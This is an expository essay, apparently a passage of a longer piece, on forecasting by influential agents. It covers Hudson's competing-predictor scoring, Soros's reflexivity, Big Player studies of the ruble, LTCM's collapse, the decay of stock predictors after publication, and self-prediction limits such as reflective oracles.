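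Othman and Sandholm proved that a decision-maker with a single forecaster can't reliably avoid this problem while always choosing the action that looks best, as long as the scoring rule treats all outcomes alike. The decision-maker could instead choose at random, giving every action some chance, but few people would commit to occasionally taking a terrible action. The decision-maker could also reward the forecaster for how good the result is, but that requires putting a value on every possible outcome.

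### Competing predictors

Hudson's solution uses at least two predictors and rewards each one with its own score minus the average score of the others. If one predictor steers the decision-maker toward a more predictable action, its rivals' scores rise as well, so it gains nothing from steering and can gain only by being more accurate than they are.

Suppose two predictors both claim that the first action has a 20% chance of success. They earn equal scores, so each receives a reward of zero. If one switches to the true figure of 50%, and the decision-maker believes the more favourable forecast for each action, the decision-maker will choose the first action. The honest predictor's expected score is −0.69 and the other's is −0.92, so the honest one's expected reward is 0.22. The shared false forecast is therefore unstable if both predictors seek the highest reward. Hudson proves that whenever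 neither predictor could gain by changing its forecasts, the decision-maker picks the truly preferred action and has an honest forecast for it. In toy experiments, this training made predictors more accurate and could remove manipulation they had already learned.

The proof assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities. If they had different information, a decision-maker who always believed the more favourable forecast might often follow whichever predictor was too optimistic. Averaging the forecasts would reduce this problem, but Hudson's result for averages covers only two predictors unless larger groups can coordinate or the decision-maker sometimes chooses at random. The payments also give predictors only a weak reason to be honest about actions the decision-maker doesn't take, so their forecasts for those actions may be unreliable.

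## How other people respond to a very large participant

The depositors and decision-makers in the previous section always reacted the same way to a given forecast. A large fund or government also faces people who study it and try to profit by guessing its next move.

### Soros's theory of reflexivity

In *Fallibility, reflexivity, and the human uncertainty principle*, Soros (2014) starts from the claim that people trying to understand events they take part in always have an overall view that is biased, inconsistent or both. He calls this fallibility. His second claim is that they act on this view, which makes the situation reflexive.

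In George Soros's account, thinking has a cognitive function, which is to understand the world, and a manipulative function, which is to change it to one's own advantage. When people try to do both at once, they can no longer use the facts as an independent test of their views. Someone who says "it is raining" can check by looking outside, because the weather doesn't depend on what anyone believes. But saying "I love you" may prompt a response that changes the speaker's own feelings, and with them the truth of the statement.

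Circularity of this kind doesn't make anything uncertain by itself. Suppose that

view = situation + mistake

situation = 10 + b × view

The second equation is the earlier feedback model, with people's view in place of the forecast. If b is 0.5 and people make no mistake, the only solution is for the situation and people's view of it to both equal 20. If people overestimate the situation by 1, it stays at 10 when their view has no influence (b = 0), rises from 20 to 21 when b is 0.5, and rises from 100 to 109 when b is 0.9.

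The view is 1 too high in each case, so people with more influence are no more wrong than people with none. But when b is 0.9, their mistake moves the situation by nine times its size, and an outsider forecasting the situation must also forecast the mistake. Soros accepts that statistics can deal with some mistakes, such as those that cause road accidents, but he thinks nobody can state the probabilities of others, such as the misconceptions behind the euro crisis. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk in 1921.

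### Booms and busts

In Soros's theory, every bubble combines a real trend with a misconception about it. At first few investors notice the trend. As more notice it, they buy, which strengthens it. If the trend then survives a setback, investors become convinced that it will last and ignore later setbacks, and their expectations move further from reality until reality can no longer support them. In the twilight period that follows, many people have stopped believing in the boom but go on buying. Finally the trend turns and prices crash, usually falling too far before they partly recover. The crash is faster than the boom because investors who borrowed money have to sell.

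One of his examples, described in a New York Review of Books review of his 2008 book, is the boom in American conglomerates in the late 1960s. These companies used their own highly priced shares to buy other companies. Suppose a conglomerate with 10 million shares earns $10 million, or $1 a share, and investors who expect fast growth pay $30 for each share. It issues 3.33 million new shares to buy a company that also earns $10 million but has a market value of only $100 million. It now earns $20 million on 13.33 million shares, or $1.50 a share, an increase of 50% even though neither business has improved. If its shares had been worth only $10, it would have had to issue 10 million new ones, and earnings would have stayed at $1 a share.

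To keep growing at this rate on the same terms, the conglomerate has to buy a company twice as large as the last one each time. The tenth would have to earn about $5 billion a year. The actual conglomerate boom faltered after the financier Saul Steinberg tried and failed to buy Chemical Bank, and investors began to question the conglomerates' reported growth.

While the boom lasted, investors who predicted rising earnings were right, partly because they and others believed the prediction. But a self-fulfilling forecast can still be wrong in some respects. Patomäki reproduces a table by Richard Henshel that separates forecasts of direction from forecasts of an exact figure. If people respond to a forecast of higher prices by buying, they make the forecast of direction more accurate, but they may make a forecast of an exact price less accurate, because their buying can push the price past it.

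### Objections to the theory

The economist Robert Solow of MIT doubted that Soros understood simultaneous equations, such as the pair above. Other critics said everyone already knows that investors' biases affect prices. Soros replied that the effect of prices on businesses, as with the conglomerates, is less obvious.

Economists may already have the tools to study this. Guala (2013), in *Reflexivity and equilibria*, argues that standard theory can describe feedback loops using models with several equilibria, like the tied election in which any of three forecasts would have come true. Standard theory can also describe informational cascades, in which people copy one another's decisions. He thinks the difficulty is that people sometimes lack the information to find the equilibria and tipping points. *Reflexivity unpacked* divides Soros's theory of reflexivity into parts that other researchers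 have already analysed well, and criticises him for largely ignoring the shared stories that lead many investors to make the same mistake.

Beinhocker (2013), in *Reflexivity, complexity, and the nature of social science*, replies that models with rational expectations include the feedback but leave out the limits to what people can know. He defines reflexivity more exactly, as a property of systems in which agents revise their picture of the world, including its basic structure, while they interact with other agents who differ from them. A thermostat isn't reflexive by this definition, because its rule never changes. Agents in a reflexive system can learn by revising their picture, but the system's complexity makes it hard to learn correctly. Davis (2013), in *Soros's reflexivity concept in a complex world*, also defends Soros's theory and credits him with showing how a pair of feedback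 loops connects the two functions of thinking.

Standard models can handle some of this. In the cobweb market where producers switched between a free forecast and an expensive one, beliefs changed over time and prices could become chaotic. But the modellers had chosen both forecasts in advance, whereas real investors can adopt an idea no modeller has thought of. Frydman and Goldberg (2013), in *Fallibility in formal macroeconomics and finance theory*, argue that mathematical models can allow for this kind of fallibility, and call their approach imperfect knowledge economics.

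The charge of vagueness is harder to answer. Soros says a boom can end early at any stage, and he doesn't claim to predict when a trend will change, so almost any history of prices would fit his sequence. He offers his trading record as a test, and admits that the approach worked for him in public markets but not in private companies. But one investor's profits could come from good judgement rather than a good theory. His public forecasts have been less successful. In 1998, for example, he wrongly predicted the imminent collapse of the world economy (Skidelsky 2001, *The World on a String*).

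### Big Players

Soros also applied his theory to the relationship between markets and the authorities. When the euro began, the authorities treated the bonds of every member government as riskless. Banks bought the bonds of the weaker governments for their slightly higher interest, until interest rates across the euro area were almost equal. The authorities' own rules had encouraged the purchases that produced these similar rates, which then seemed to confirm that the bonds were equally safe. Investors stopped treating the bonds as equally safe after Greece revealed a much larger deficit than they had expected.

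Roger Koppl and several co-authors have developed a theory of how powerful actors affect other people's expectations. *Big Players in Slovenia* (Koppl and Mramor, 2003) defines a Big Player as an actor who influences the market, is relatively insensitive to profit and loss, and uses discretion rather than following a rule. A central bank that decides each case as it arises would be an example. Traders then have to forecast the Big Player's decisions as well as the businesses and economies they invest in, and the signals they used to rely on become less useful.

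To show when a trader should stop relying on a signal, Koppl and Mramor use a condition from the economist Ronald Heiner. A signal to buy is worth following if

r / w > (l / g) × (1 − π) / π

Here π is the chance that it is a good time to buy, r is the chance of seeing the signal at a good time, and w is the chance of seeing it at a bad time. The gain from buying at a good time is g, and the loss from buying at a bad time is l. Suppose one day in five is a good day to buy, and g and l are equal. The signal is then worth following only if r/w is above 4. A signal that appears on 75% of good days and 15% of bad days has a ratio of 5, so it qualifies. If a finance minister's interventions change these figures to 60% and 20%, the ratio falls to 3, and traders should ignore the signal.

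Many traders manage other people's money, and their clients compare them with other managers. A manager who loses money alone may be fired, because they can't blame the market as they could if everyone had lost money. Good information gives managers a reason to risk trading differently from the others. When a Big Player makes that information unreliable, managers have more reason to copy one another, and a price that starts to rise may keep rising because traders see others buying.

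### The ruble under two ministers

In 1996, Koppl and Leland Yeager tested the theory on the late nineteenth-century Russian ruble, which had no fixed value in gold or silver. Nikolai Bunge, finance minister from May 1881 to January 1887, refused on principle to intervene in the currency market. His successor, Ivan Vyshnegradsky, intervened often in Berlin and seemed to enjoy outwitting the speculators there. Yeager collected the ruble's price in German marks for January 1883 to March 1892 from two German newspapers of the time.

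If Vyshnegradsky's interventions caused herding, the ruble should have moved in longer trends while he was minister. Koppl and Yeager looked for these with rescaled-range analysis, a method that the hydrologist H. E. Hurst had developed. It takes the daily changes over some period, subtracts their average and adds them up day by day. The range is the distance between the highest and lowest points of this running total. Dividing the range by the standard deviation of the daily changes allows a fair comparison between calm and volatile periods. For long periods, the result grows roughly as

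length of period ^ h

where h is the Hurst coefficient. If changes are independent, h is 0.5, so the rescaled range doubles when the period becomes four times as long. If movements in one direction tend to continue, h is higher and the range grows faster. Koppl and Yeager found more persistence under Vyshnegradsky than under Bunge, as their theory predicted.

Koppl and Nardone (1997) applied a different test to the same data in *The Angular Distribution of Asset Returns in Delay Space*. They counted how often the ruble moved by about the same percentage on two successive days, in the same or opposite directions, and compared this with how often it would happen if each day's change were independent of the last.

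| Minister | Expected cases | Actual cases | Chance of at least this many if changes were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bunge | 74.6 | 88 | 6.5% |
| Vyshnegradsky | 49.4 | 73 | 0.08% |

The pattern is much clearer under Vyshnegradsky, but the result for Bunge only just misses the usual 5% threshold, so the two periods may differ only in degree. Koppl and Nardone also found that, under Vyshnegradsky, days without any change tended to come before falls, and they could not explain why.

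The main weakness of the ruble studies is that they compare only two ministers, and other things changed in the same years. In November 1887 Bismarck's government stopped the German central bank from accepting Russian securities as collateral for loans. In 1891 Russia suffered a famine and banned grain exports. Either event could have produced trends or large swings in the ruble without any herding. The studies also infer herding from prices, without observing whether traders copied one another. They rely on rescaled-range analysis, and Andrew Lo argued in 1991 that the original version of this method can make short-lived patterns look like lasting ones.

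Persistence can make price changes easier to predict. A trader can profit by following a trend, although it may reverse at any time, whereas nobody can forecast the next change from past prices if changes are independent. The evidence that the ruble became harder to forecast under Vyshnegradsky is therefore indirect. Koppl (2002), in *Big Players in Czarist Russia*, reports that the ruble fluctuated within a narrower range under Bunge, which probably mattered more to a merchant than whether its daily changes were independent.

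Koppl and Mramor repeated the rescaled-range test in Slovenia, where the central bank began issuing large amounts of high-yielding notes in 1994. The amounts changed so often that traders found them hard to follow. The Hurst coefficient of the stock index rose from 0.53 before the issue to 0.73 after it, and those of two individual shares also rose. But an investor could earn almost 25% in 51 days on the new notes, and average daily trading in shares and long-term bonds fell by 31%. This drop in trading could have changed how prices moved even if traders had known the bank's plans exactly.

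### A large actor that follows a rule

Bunge's ministry was as powerful as Vyshnegradsky's, but by the theory's definition he wasn't a Big Player, because he followed a strict rule. An actor can also intervene heavily and still be predictable. Suppose news would move a currency by n, where n has a variance of 1, and a minister always offsets half of the movement. A trader who knows the rule and sees the news can forecast the price exactly. Now suppose the minister instead buys and sells in the same typical amounts for private reasons unrelated to the news. The trader's forecasts then have an error variance of 0.25.

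A known rule can also help the large actor, because people's responses are easier to predict when they understand the rule. Lucas made this argument about governments.

But people have to believe the actor can keep to its rule. By 1992 the British government had promised to keep the pound above a minimum value against the German mark. Speculators therefore knew exactly which price the government would defend. They sold so many pounds that the government gave up, and George Soros's fund reportedly made more than a billion dollars.

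### Holmes and Moriarty

A participant whose opponents gain by anticipating its actions faces the same problem as Sherlock Holmes in an example Morgenstern gave in 1928. Holmes takes a train from London to Dover, where he can escape to the Continent. The train stops once on the way, at Canterbury. Professor Moriarty follows him and wants to get off at the same station. If Holmes expects Moriarty to go to Dover, he should get off at Canterbury. But Moriarty can work this out and get off at Canterbury too, in which case Holmes should go to Dover, and so on without end.

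Game theory later resolved the regress. Suppose that Moriarty wins if he and Holmes choose the same station, and Holmes wins if they don't. If Holmes chose Canterbury 55% of the time and Moriarty knew it, Moriarty could always go there and catch him 55% of the time. Holmes can avoid giving him this advantage only by choosing each station with equal probability, and Moriarty has to do the same. Each then guesses the other's choice correctly half the time, and neither can do better by reasoning further.

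In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern assumed that Sherlock Holmes, fleeing Moriarty by train, would rather reach Dover safely than get off safely at Canterbury. In their solution, Moriarty has a 60% chance of going to Dover and Holmes has a 60% chance of getting off at Canterbury, so Moriarty has a 48% chance of catching him. Each man knows the odds of the other's choice but gains no advantage from knowing them.

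If a fund has to sell a large holding on either Monday or Tuesday, other traders can profit by predicting the day and selling just before it does. Nobody would gain enough from predicting a small investor's sale to make the effort worthwhile. So as an agent grows, people who used to ignore it may become opponents who study it. Predicting these opponents better still helps the agent if they have habits, and people are poor at choosing at random. But the advantage disappears if they learn to randomise properly.

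In a coordination game, by contrast, both sides want to be predictable. Two friends who lose each other in a town each want to go wherever the other is going, so both benefit if either can predict the other's choice. A large participant can make coordination easier because everyone can see what it does. For example, if a country's biggest carmaker chooses a charging plug, smaller carmakers and charging station owners have a reason to choose the same one, and the biggest carmaker can predict that they will.

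An attack on a currency is also a coordination game among the people selling it. Corsetti, Dasgupta and colleagues (2000), in *Does One Soros Make a Difference*, modelled one large investor and many small ones, who each decide whether to sell using private information about the economy. The large investor's presence makes the small ones sell more aggressively, even if they can't see what it does.

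Suppose a central bank can buy $10 billion of its own currency before it has to give up defending the exchange rate, and a hundred traders can each sell $110 million. A trader who joins the attack will succeed only if at least 90 others sell too. If a single investor replaces fifty of these traders and sells $5.5 billion at once, a small trader needs only that investor and 40 others. The small traders then have fewer separate decisions to worry about, so they can be more confident that the attack will succeed.

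*The Role of Large Players* reports that some policymakers worry that large investors, or "big elephants in small ponds", may trigger crises that economic conditions don't justify. A large investor can make the market less stable for the central bank because its presence makes an attack more likely. But the large investor can predict the other sellers more easily, because they are more willing to sell when it does.

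### Long-Term Capital Management

Other traders can coordinate with a large fund at first and later work against it. This happened to Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), an American hedge fund founded in 1993 by the bond trader John Meriwether. Its partners included the economists Myron Scholes and Robert C. Merton, whose father had coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy". LTCM looked for pairs of similar assets whose prices differed slightly, bought the cheaper one, bet against the more expensive one and waited for the gap to close.

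These gaps were small, so the fund borrowed heavily to make the trades worthwhile. At the start of 1998 it had about $4.7 billion of its own capital and about $125 billion of assets. It also held derivative contracts on underlying amounts of more than $1 trillion. A loss of 1% on the assets would have cost it more than a quarter of its capital.

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied the fund's collapse in *Long-Term Capital Management and the Sociology of Arbitrage* (2003), using interviews and price data. He argued that LTCM's success had led banks and other funds to imitate it, and that their overlapping positions formed a "superportfolio". At first the imitators helped LTCM, because their trades also helped close the price gaps. But if some of them had to sell, prices would move against all of them.

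In the summer of 1998 the bank Salomon Smith Barney began closing positions similar to LTCM's. In August Russia defaulted on part of its debt, and nervous investors sold risky assets everywhere. As the gaps widened, they became more attractive to anyone who could wait, but other funds had also lost money and sold instead of buying. LTCM lost 44% of its capital in August.

Meriwether told his investors about the losses in a letter at the start of September, and the letter quickly became public. Other traders now knew that the fund was in trouble and could guess much of what it would have to sell. According to MacKenzie, prices moved especially sharply against positions that people knew or suspected LTCM held. Even bonds whose value depended on hurricanes fell, although hurricanes had not become any more likely. One partner told MacKenzie that the few positions the market didn't know about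 recovered quickly.

The fund couldn't have learned from its past records how strongly prices would react to its selling. Suppose it sells enough to widen a gap by 0.2 points. If it has no imitators, that is the whole effect. If every 0.1 points of widening makes imitators sell enough to add another 0.05, the gap ends up 0.4 points wider. If there are more imitators and they add 0.09, it ends up 2 points wider. The fund's success attracts imitators, so its past experience of how prices respond becomes a worse guide to what will happen when it needs to sell.

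In MacKenzie's account, size was only one cause of LTCM's failure. A fund with the same positions and much less debt could have waited for prices to recover, and investors' fear after the Russian default would have widened many of the gaps even if LTCM had not existed. In late September a group of banks bought a 90% stake in the fund for about $3.6 billion, and they later made a small profit. LTCM had been roughly right about which way many prices would eventually move, but it could not survive its losses in the meantime.

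The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, another large participant, organised this rescue. Soros, the best-known theorist of reflexivity, had predicted a global collapse that year, and Skidelsky notes that Soros later admitted he had not foreseen the rescue.

### Predictors that stop working after publication

Like the farmers in the cobweb model, many small investors acting on the same forecast can move prices as much as one large participant. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff examined 97 characteristics that researchers had found to predict which shares would do better. For each one, they calculated the return from buying the shares it favoured and betting against those it didn't. They compared this return over the years the original study covered, the years between the end of its data and its publication, and the years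 after.

Returns were 26% lower than in the original study in the period before publication, and 58% lower after it. A strategy that earned 1% a month in the study would have earned 0.74% before publication and 0.42% after it.

The 26% fall may be partly due to chance. Researchers test many possible predictors and are more likely to publish those that happened to do well in their data, so later returns would shrink even if nobody traded on the findings. McLean and Pontiff treat 26% as the most this bias could explain, because some investors probably learned of the results before publication. They attribute the further fall of 32 percentage points to investors who read the research and traded on it.

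Some of their other results support this explanation. Returns fell more after publication for the predictors that had looked most profitable. They fell less when the strategy relied on shares that were risky or expensive to trade, which investors would find harder to exploit. After publication, a predictor's returns also moved more closely with those of other published predictors, as they would if the same investors were using them all.

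Trading also became much cheaper over these decades, which would have helped investors remove pricing errors whether or not anyone published them. Heiko Jacobs and Sebastian Müller (2020) studied 241 predictors in 39 stock markets and found a reliable fall in returns after publication only in the United States. Investors may have applied the research mainly to American shares, where trading is cheap, or something else may have changed in the American market.

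A fund that avoids this competition by keeping its predictor secret still moves prices when it trades. Suppose it correctly values a share at $100 when the price is $98, and every $100 million it spends raises the price by $1. If it spends $1 million, it earns about 2%. If it spends $200 million, it pushes the price up to $100 and earns about 1%, because it pays $99 on average. If it spends $400 million, it pays an average of $100 and earns nothing, even though its valuation was right.

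## Whether an agent can predict its own future knowledge and choices

A fund that owns 1% of a market can forecast next year's prices without thinking much about its own trades. A fund that owns half of it can't, because its trades will be one of the main things that move prices. Suppose that

price change = news + c × the fund's net purchases

where the news and the purchases are independent and, as far as the fund can tell today, each has a variance of 1. Its forecast then has an error variance of 1 + c². If c is 0.1, that is 1.01, and nearly all of the uncertainty is about the news. If c is 3, it is 10, and nine tenths of the uncertainty is about what the fund itself will do.

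The fund may not know what it will do next year because it will act on information it doesn't have yet, or because it hasn't decided. Several philosophers and mathematicians have argued that no agent, however capable, can completely remove this kind of ignorance.

### Popper's argument about future knowledge

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Karl Popper attacked historicism, his name for the view that social scientists can discover the patterns of history and use them to predict its course. *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* sets out the argument of his preface in five steps:

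1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. We can't use rational or scientific methods to predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. We therefore can't predict the future course of history.
4. A theoretical history, comparable to theoretical physics, is therefore impossible.
5. Historicism therefore has a misguided aim, and it collapses.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. Popper had tried to prove something similar in 1950, in a paper about whether a machine could predict its own future. In *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, Rummens and Cuypers (2009) review his arguments. One was that a physical predictor can't contain enough information about itself. Another used Gödel's incompleteness results to argue that a computer can't predict whether it will later be able to answer a certain mathematical question about its own information.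 Rummens and Cuypers reply that an engineer could build a predictor that answers mathematical questions with an error message, which would be easy to predict.

There is a simpler argument for the second step. If a chemist could say today exactly what she will discover tomorrow, she would have discovered it today. But this applies only to the content of a discovery. A drug company that starts a trial in January may know that by December it will have found out whether the drug works. Suppose it now thinks there is a 30% chance that the drug works, and the trial will settle the matter. It then has a 30% chance of becoming certain that the drug works and a 70% chance of becoming certain that it doesn't. The average of its possible future beliefs is 30%, the same as its present belief. This is true of any agent that expects to update its beliefs by Bayes' theorem:

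probability now = average of the probabilities it may hold later

If the company expected its confidence to rise on average, it should already be more confident. It can predict when it will learn something and how far its beliefs are likely to move. It can even predict that its confidence will probably fall, as long as the likely fall of 30 points and the less likely rise of 70 average out to no change.

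People can also predict some effects of discoveries without knowing what the discoveries will be. For decades, chip makers predicted fairly accurately that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years, even though nobody knew the later designs in advance. Other forecasts depend on what the discovery is. Someone in 1900 forecasting the wars of the next century would have needed to know that splitting uranium atoms releases enormous energy.

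Popper accepted that his argument rules out predicting history only to the extent that new knowledge may influence it. According to a passage quoted in the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?*, economists, for example, can still test a theory by predicting what will happen under certain conditions.

An agent's future knowledge is easier to predict when others already have that knowledge. A teacher knows in September much of what her pupils will have learned by June, and a small firm can often guess what it will learn by looking at larger competitors. An agent that knows more than everyone else has nobody to copy from. Popper's argument is strongest for such an agent if it is also very influential, because much of the world will then depend on what it finds out next.

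### A device that does the opposite

Even an agent with complete information can fail to predict something simple. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box with a red light and a green light. When someone enters a prediction of which light will flash, the box flashes the other one. Nobody who has to enter a prediction can be right, however much they know and however fast they calculate. In the terms used earlier, the prediction has no fixed point.

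Such a box would be easy to build, and it could follow strict rules. It is therefore compatible with determinism, which holds that the state of the universe at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens later. Rummens and Cuypers explain why with a few equations. Let U₀ be the initial state of the universe, P the prediction that a computer enters, and A what the box does. If determinism is true, the initial state fixes both:

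P = g(U₀) and A = h(U₀)

Nothing prevents an observer outside the universe from making a separate prediction, P\*, that equals A. The computer's own prediction is correct only if P = A. The initial state fixes both P and A without guaranteeing that they match, and the box guarantees that they differ.

The computer may even know what will happen. Suppose it is programmed to enter "red" whenever it can't find a correct prediction. It can then work out that it will enter "red" and that the box will flash green. But if it entered "green" instead, the box would flash red, so the computer can know the correct answer only as long as it doesn't enter it.

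An agent can sometimes defy a prediction even when it is kept private. The philosopher Michael Scriven, whose 1965 paper started much of this debate, imagined an opponent who has the same information as the predictor, works out the prediction independently and then does the opposite. The physicist Donald MacKay argued that a person's brain state remains "logically indeterminate" until the moment of choice, even in a deterministic universe, and he used this to defend free will. Rummens and Cuypers reject the link between freedom and unpredictability, because a machine without free will can be just as hard to predict. Dorst's *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* argues that the existing solutions to the paradox are inadequate. Syrakos's *Free will and the paradox of predictability* (2024) denies that the paradox shows a deterministic universe to be unpredictable.

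In practice, what matters is how strongly a prediction affects the outcome. Ismael notes that this interference is negligible for tides but extremely disruptive in social life. As an agent becomes more influential, the interference is negligible for fewer of the things it wants to forecast.

An agent can also defeat its own predictions. Dzhafarov, in a review of Syrakos's paper, imagines an all-knowing demon trying to predict whether it will itself move or stay put in exactly one hour. The demon can do the opposite of whatever it predicts, but it can just as easily do what it predicted. In Ismael's example, someone asks a computer what answer it is about to display, and any answer it displays is right. In the feedback-slope model, this is a slope of 1 with m equal to zero, so every forecast is a fixed point. A diner who says "I'll have the soup" and then orders it is in the same position.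 The prediction is correct, but the evidence didn't favour soup over salad, so the diner had to choose on other grounds.

### Two devices that predict each other

The physicist David Wolpert has proved limits on prediction that don't depend on what the laws of physics are. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) treats anything that observes, remembers or predicts as an "inference device". Such a device is like a box with a dial that selects a yes-or-no question and a lamp that lights up for yes. The device can infer a quantity if, for each value the quantity might have, there is a dial setting that selects the question of whether it has that value, and the lamp gives the right answer in every possible history of the universe in which the dial is at that setting.

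No device can infer everything. For instance, a device that answers "yes" by turning on its lamp can't infer the lamp's state, because it would have to answer whether the lamp is off, and the lamp can't be on exactly when it is off.

Wolpert's later paper, *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), also proves that no two "distinguishable" devices can infer each other's conclusions. Two devices are distinguishable if any setting of one dial can occur with any setting of the other. Suppose device A's dial is set to the question "Is B's lamp on?" and B's dial is set to "Is A's lamp off?" A's answer is correct only if the lamps are in the same state, and B's is correct only if they are in different states, so at least one answer must be wrong.

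The proof assumes that both dials can take any setting. If something linked the dials so that this pair of settings never occurred, both devices could always be right. The proof also rules out only perfect accuracy. Suppose each dial is set at random to ask whether the other lamp is on or off. The two questions conflict half the time, and in those cases exactly one device is right. Each device could therefore be right 75% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The theorem means that two rival governments can't both be infallible about each other, but it doesn't rule out both forecasting each other well.

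### Predicting a choice while making it

The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued that people deciding what to do should not assign probabilities to their own options. One argument concerns betting, a common way to measure confidence. Suppose a diner can buy a ticket that pays $10 if she orders soup. She might pay $9 for it even if she had been leaning towards salad, because she can then order soup and make a dollar. The price shows how much the ticket is worth to her, not how likely she thought she was to order soup.

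She doesn't need this probability to choose, either. She can work out how good each option would be using

value of an option = sum of (probability of each result if she takes it × value of that result)

and the probability that she will take the option doesn't appear anywhere in this formula.

Critics such as Wlodek Rabinowicz and Alan Hájek reply that the betting argument shows only that bets measure this belief poorly, so the belief may still exist. For example, a diner who has ordered soup on 95 of her last 100 visits has good evidence about what she will order today, even as she reads the menu.

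Levi and Spohn's claim concerns only the choice someone is making now. A fund deciding what to buy this morning can still estimate what it is likely to buy next year. Some mathematical models of ideal agents work similarly. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) discusses one called Self-AIXI. It predicts how it will behave later, rather than planning all its future actions, and chooses the present action with the highest expected reward given that prediction. Its formula uses probabilities for its later actions but not for the one it is choosing, so it doesn't conflict with Levi and Spohn's claim.

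*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that predict their own actions together with everything else they observe. If such an agent finds that similar agents tend to act as it does, it can use its own behaviour to predict theirs. Suppose two copies of a program play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. If the copies make the same choice with probability r, a copy can expect 3r points if it cooperates and 4 − 3r if it defects. By this reckoning, it should cooperate if r is above two thirds.

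Many decision theorists would reject this reasoning because one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's, and defecting earns an extra point whatever the other copy does. But they can accept that the choices are correlated, and a forecaster needs only that correlation. An agent surrounded by copies or imitators can predict much of its surroundings if it can predict itself.

### Reflective oracles

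If agents try to predict each other by simulation, each simulation contains another one and the calculation never ends. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes a way around this in theory. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that any program can query to find out whether another program's probability of outputting 1 is greater than some number p. The oracle returns yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is less. If the probability is exactly p, it may return a random answer. The other program may also query the oracle.

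A program can ask an oracle whether it is more likely than not to produce a 1, and then do the opposite of what the answer implies, much like Ismael's box. The oracle is allowed to answer at random when the probability is exactly one half. It can therefore answer yes half the time, because the program then produces a 1 half the time. As with the randomised forecasts discussed earlier, the probability is correct, but no single answer helps anyone guess what the program will do.

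Agents can use the oracle to choose between two actions, 0 and 1. Write u₀ and u₁ for how good the results of the actions would be, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent asks the oracle about a program that produces a 1 with probability

(u₁ − u₀ + 1) / 2

If u₀ is 0.8 and u₁ is 0.6, this probability is 0.4, which is below one half, so the oracle answers no and the agent takes action 0. The answer can be random only if the two actions are equally good. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that agents that choose this way play a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could do better by changing only its own strategy.

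All the agents have to consult the same oracle, which is a strong assumption. When two drivers meet on a narrow road with no rule about which side to use, they avoid a crash if both keep left or both keep right. If they consulted different oracles, one might keep left and the other right. A shared oracle can make them agree, but it could also make each driver pick a side at random, and they would then crash half the time. Real drivers rely on a law, a custom or past experience to choose a side.

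Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, used reflective oracles to study agents that learn about one another. An agent using Bayes' theorem learns to predict the others if its initial beliefs give some probability, however small, to how they actually behave. This condition can be hard to meet. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, each player might believe that the other will cooperate until a certain round, or until someone defects, and then always defect. The best response is a strategy of the same kind, so each player's beliefs allow for what the other will do. But if the players also consider tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response may be a strategy that neither had considered. Leike and colleagues solved this problem with a set of strategies that includes every strategy a computer could follow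 and the best responses to beliefs about the whole set.

No computer can be a reflective oracle, though. Suppose a program could calculate, to within one third, the probability that the oracle will answer yes to any question. A second program could then use this calculation to estimate how likely the oracle is to answer yes when asked whether the second program is more likely than not to output 1. The second program outputs 0 if the estimate is above one half, and 1 otherwise. Because it contains no randomness, its probability of outputting 1 is either 0% or 100%, so the oracle must always answer correctly. But the program always does the opposite of that answer, which is a contradiction. The original example avoided this because its program could only ask the oracle a question and receive a random answer, not calculate the probability of each answer.

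Computers can still approximate a reflective oracle. Leike and colleagues describe a procedure that considers the first k questions, runs each program for at most k steps, and looks for answers that are consistent so far. As k increases, the answers approach those of a true reflective oracle, but nobody can tell in general how large k must be before a particular answer is reliable.

For some finite sets of questions, Fallenstein and colleagues show how to find the oracle's answers by finding a Nash equilibrium of a game. If there are n questions and each program consults the oracle at most B times, the game has n × (2B + 1) players, so ten questions with at most three consultations each require 70 players. Standard methods can find the equilibrium, though they can be very slow for large games.

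### Commitments and goals

People often make their future actions predictable by committing to them. A company can sign a ten-year contract, and a government can pass a law that is hard to repeal. Other people benefit from knowing what a large agent will do, as Lucas argued about policy rules, and the agent's own forecasts may improve too. But an agent that has committed itself can't make full use of what it learns later.

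The thermostat model can show both effects. The outcome is again s + e + action, and the agent will see s before it acts. This time it has to make its forecast earlier, before it sees s. Suppose its action also affects something else:

side effect = v + 2 × action

where s, e and v are independent and each has a variance of 1. The table gives the error variance of the agent's early forecasts under three plans.

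| Plan | Its own action | Outcome | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Offset half of s | 0.25 | 1.25 | 2 |
| Offset all of s | 1 | 1 | 5 |

If the agent commits to doing nothing, it can predict its own action perfectly, but it predicts the outcome worst. It predicts the outcome as well as possible if it commits to offsetting s completely, although it then can't predict its action. The purchases made by the fund at the start of this section were unrelated to the news, so they added to the uncertainty. If the fund used its purchases to offset the effect of the news on prices, it could predict prices better without knowing what it would buy.

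In 2008 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky used chess to make a similar point. Someone watching a grandmaster play a beginner can be almost sure who will win without being able to predict the grandmaster's moves. Under the usual chess rating system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% on average, counting a draw as half a win. But a spectator who had a 50% chance of guessing each of the stronger player's moves would have only about a one in a trillion chance of guessing 40 in a row.

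This works because the spectator knows what the player is trying to do and that the opponent is much weaker. If the two players were equally good, knowing that both wanted to win wouldn't help predict the result. A large agent also has to know its own future goals, and these may change as it learns more.

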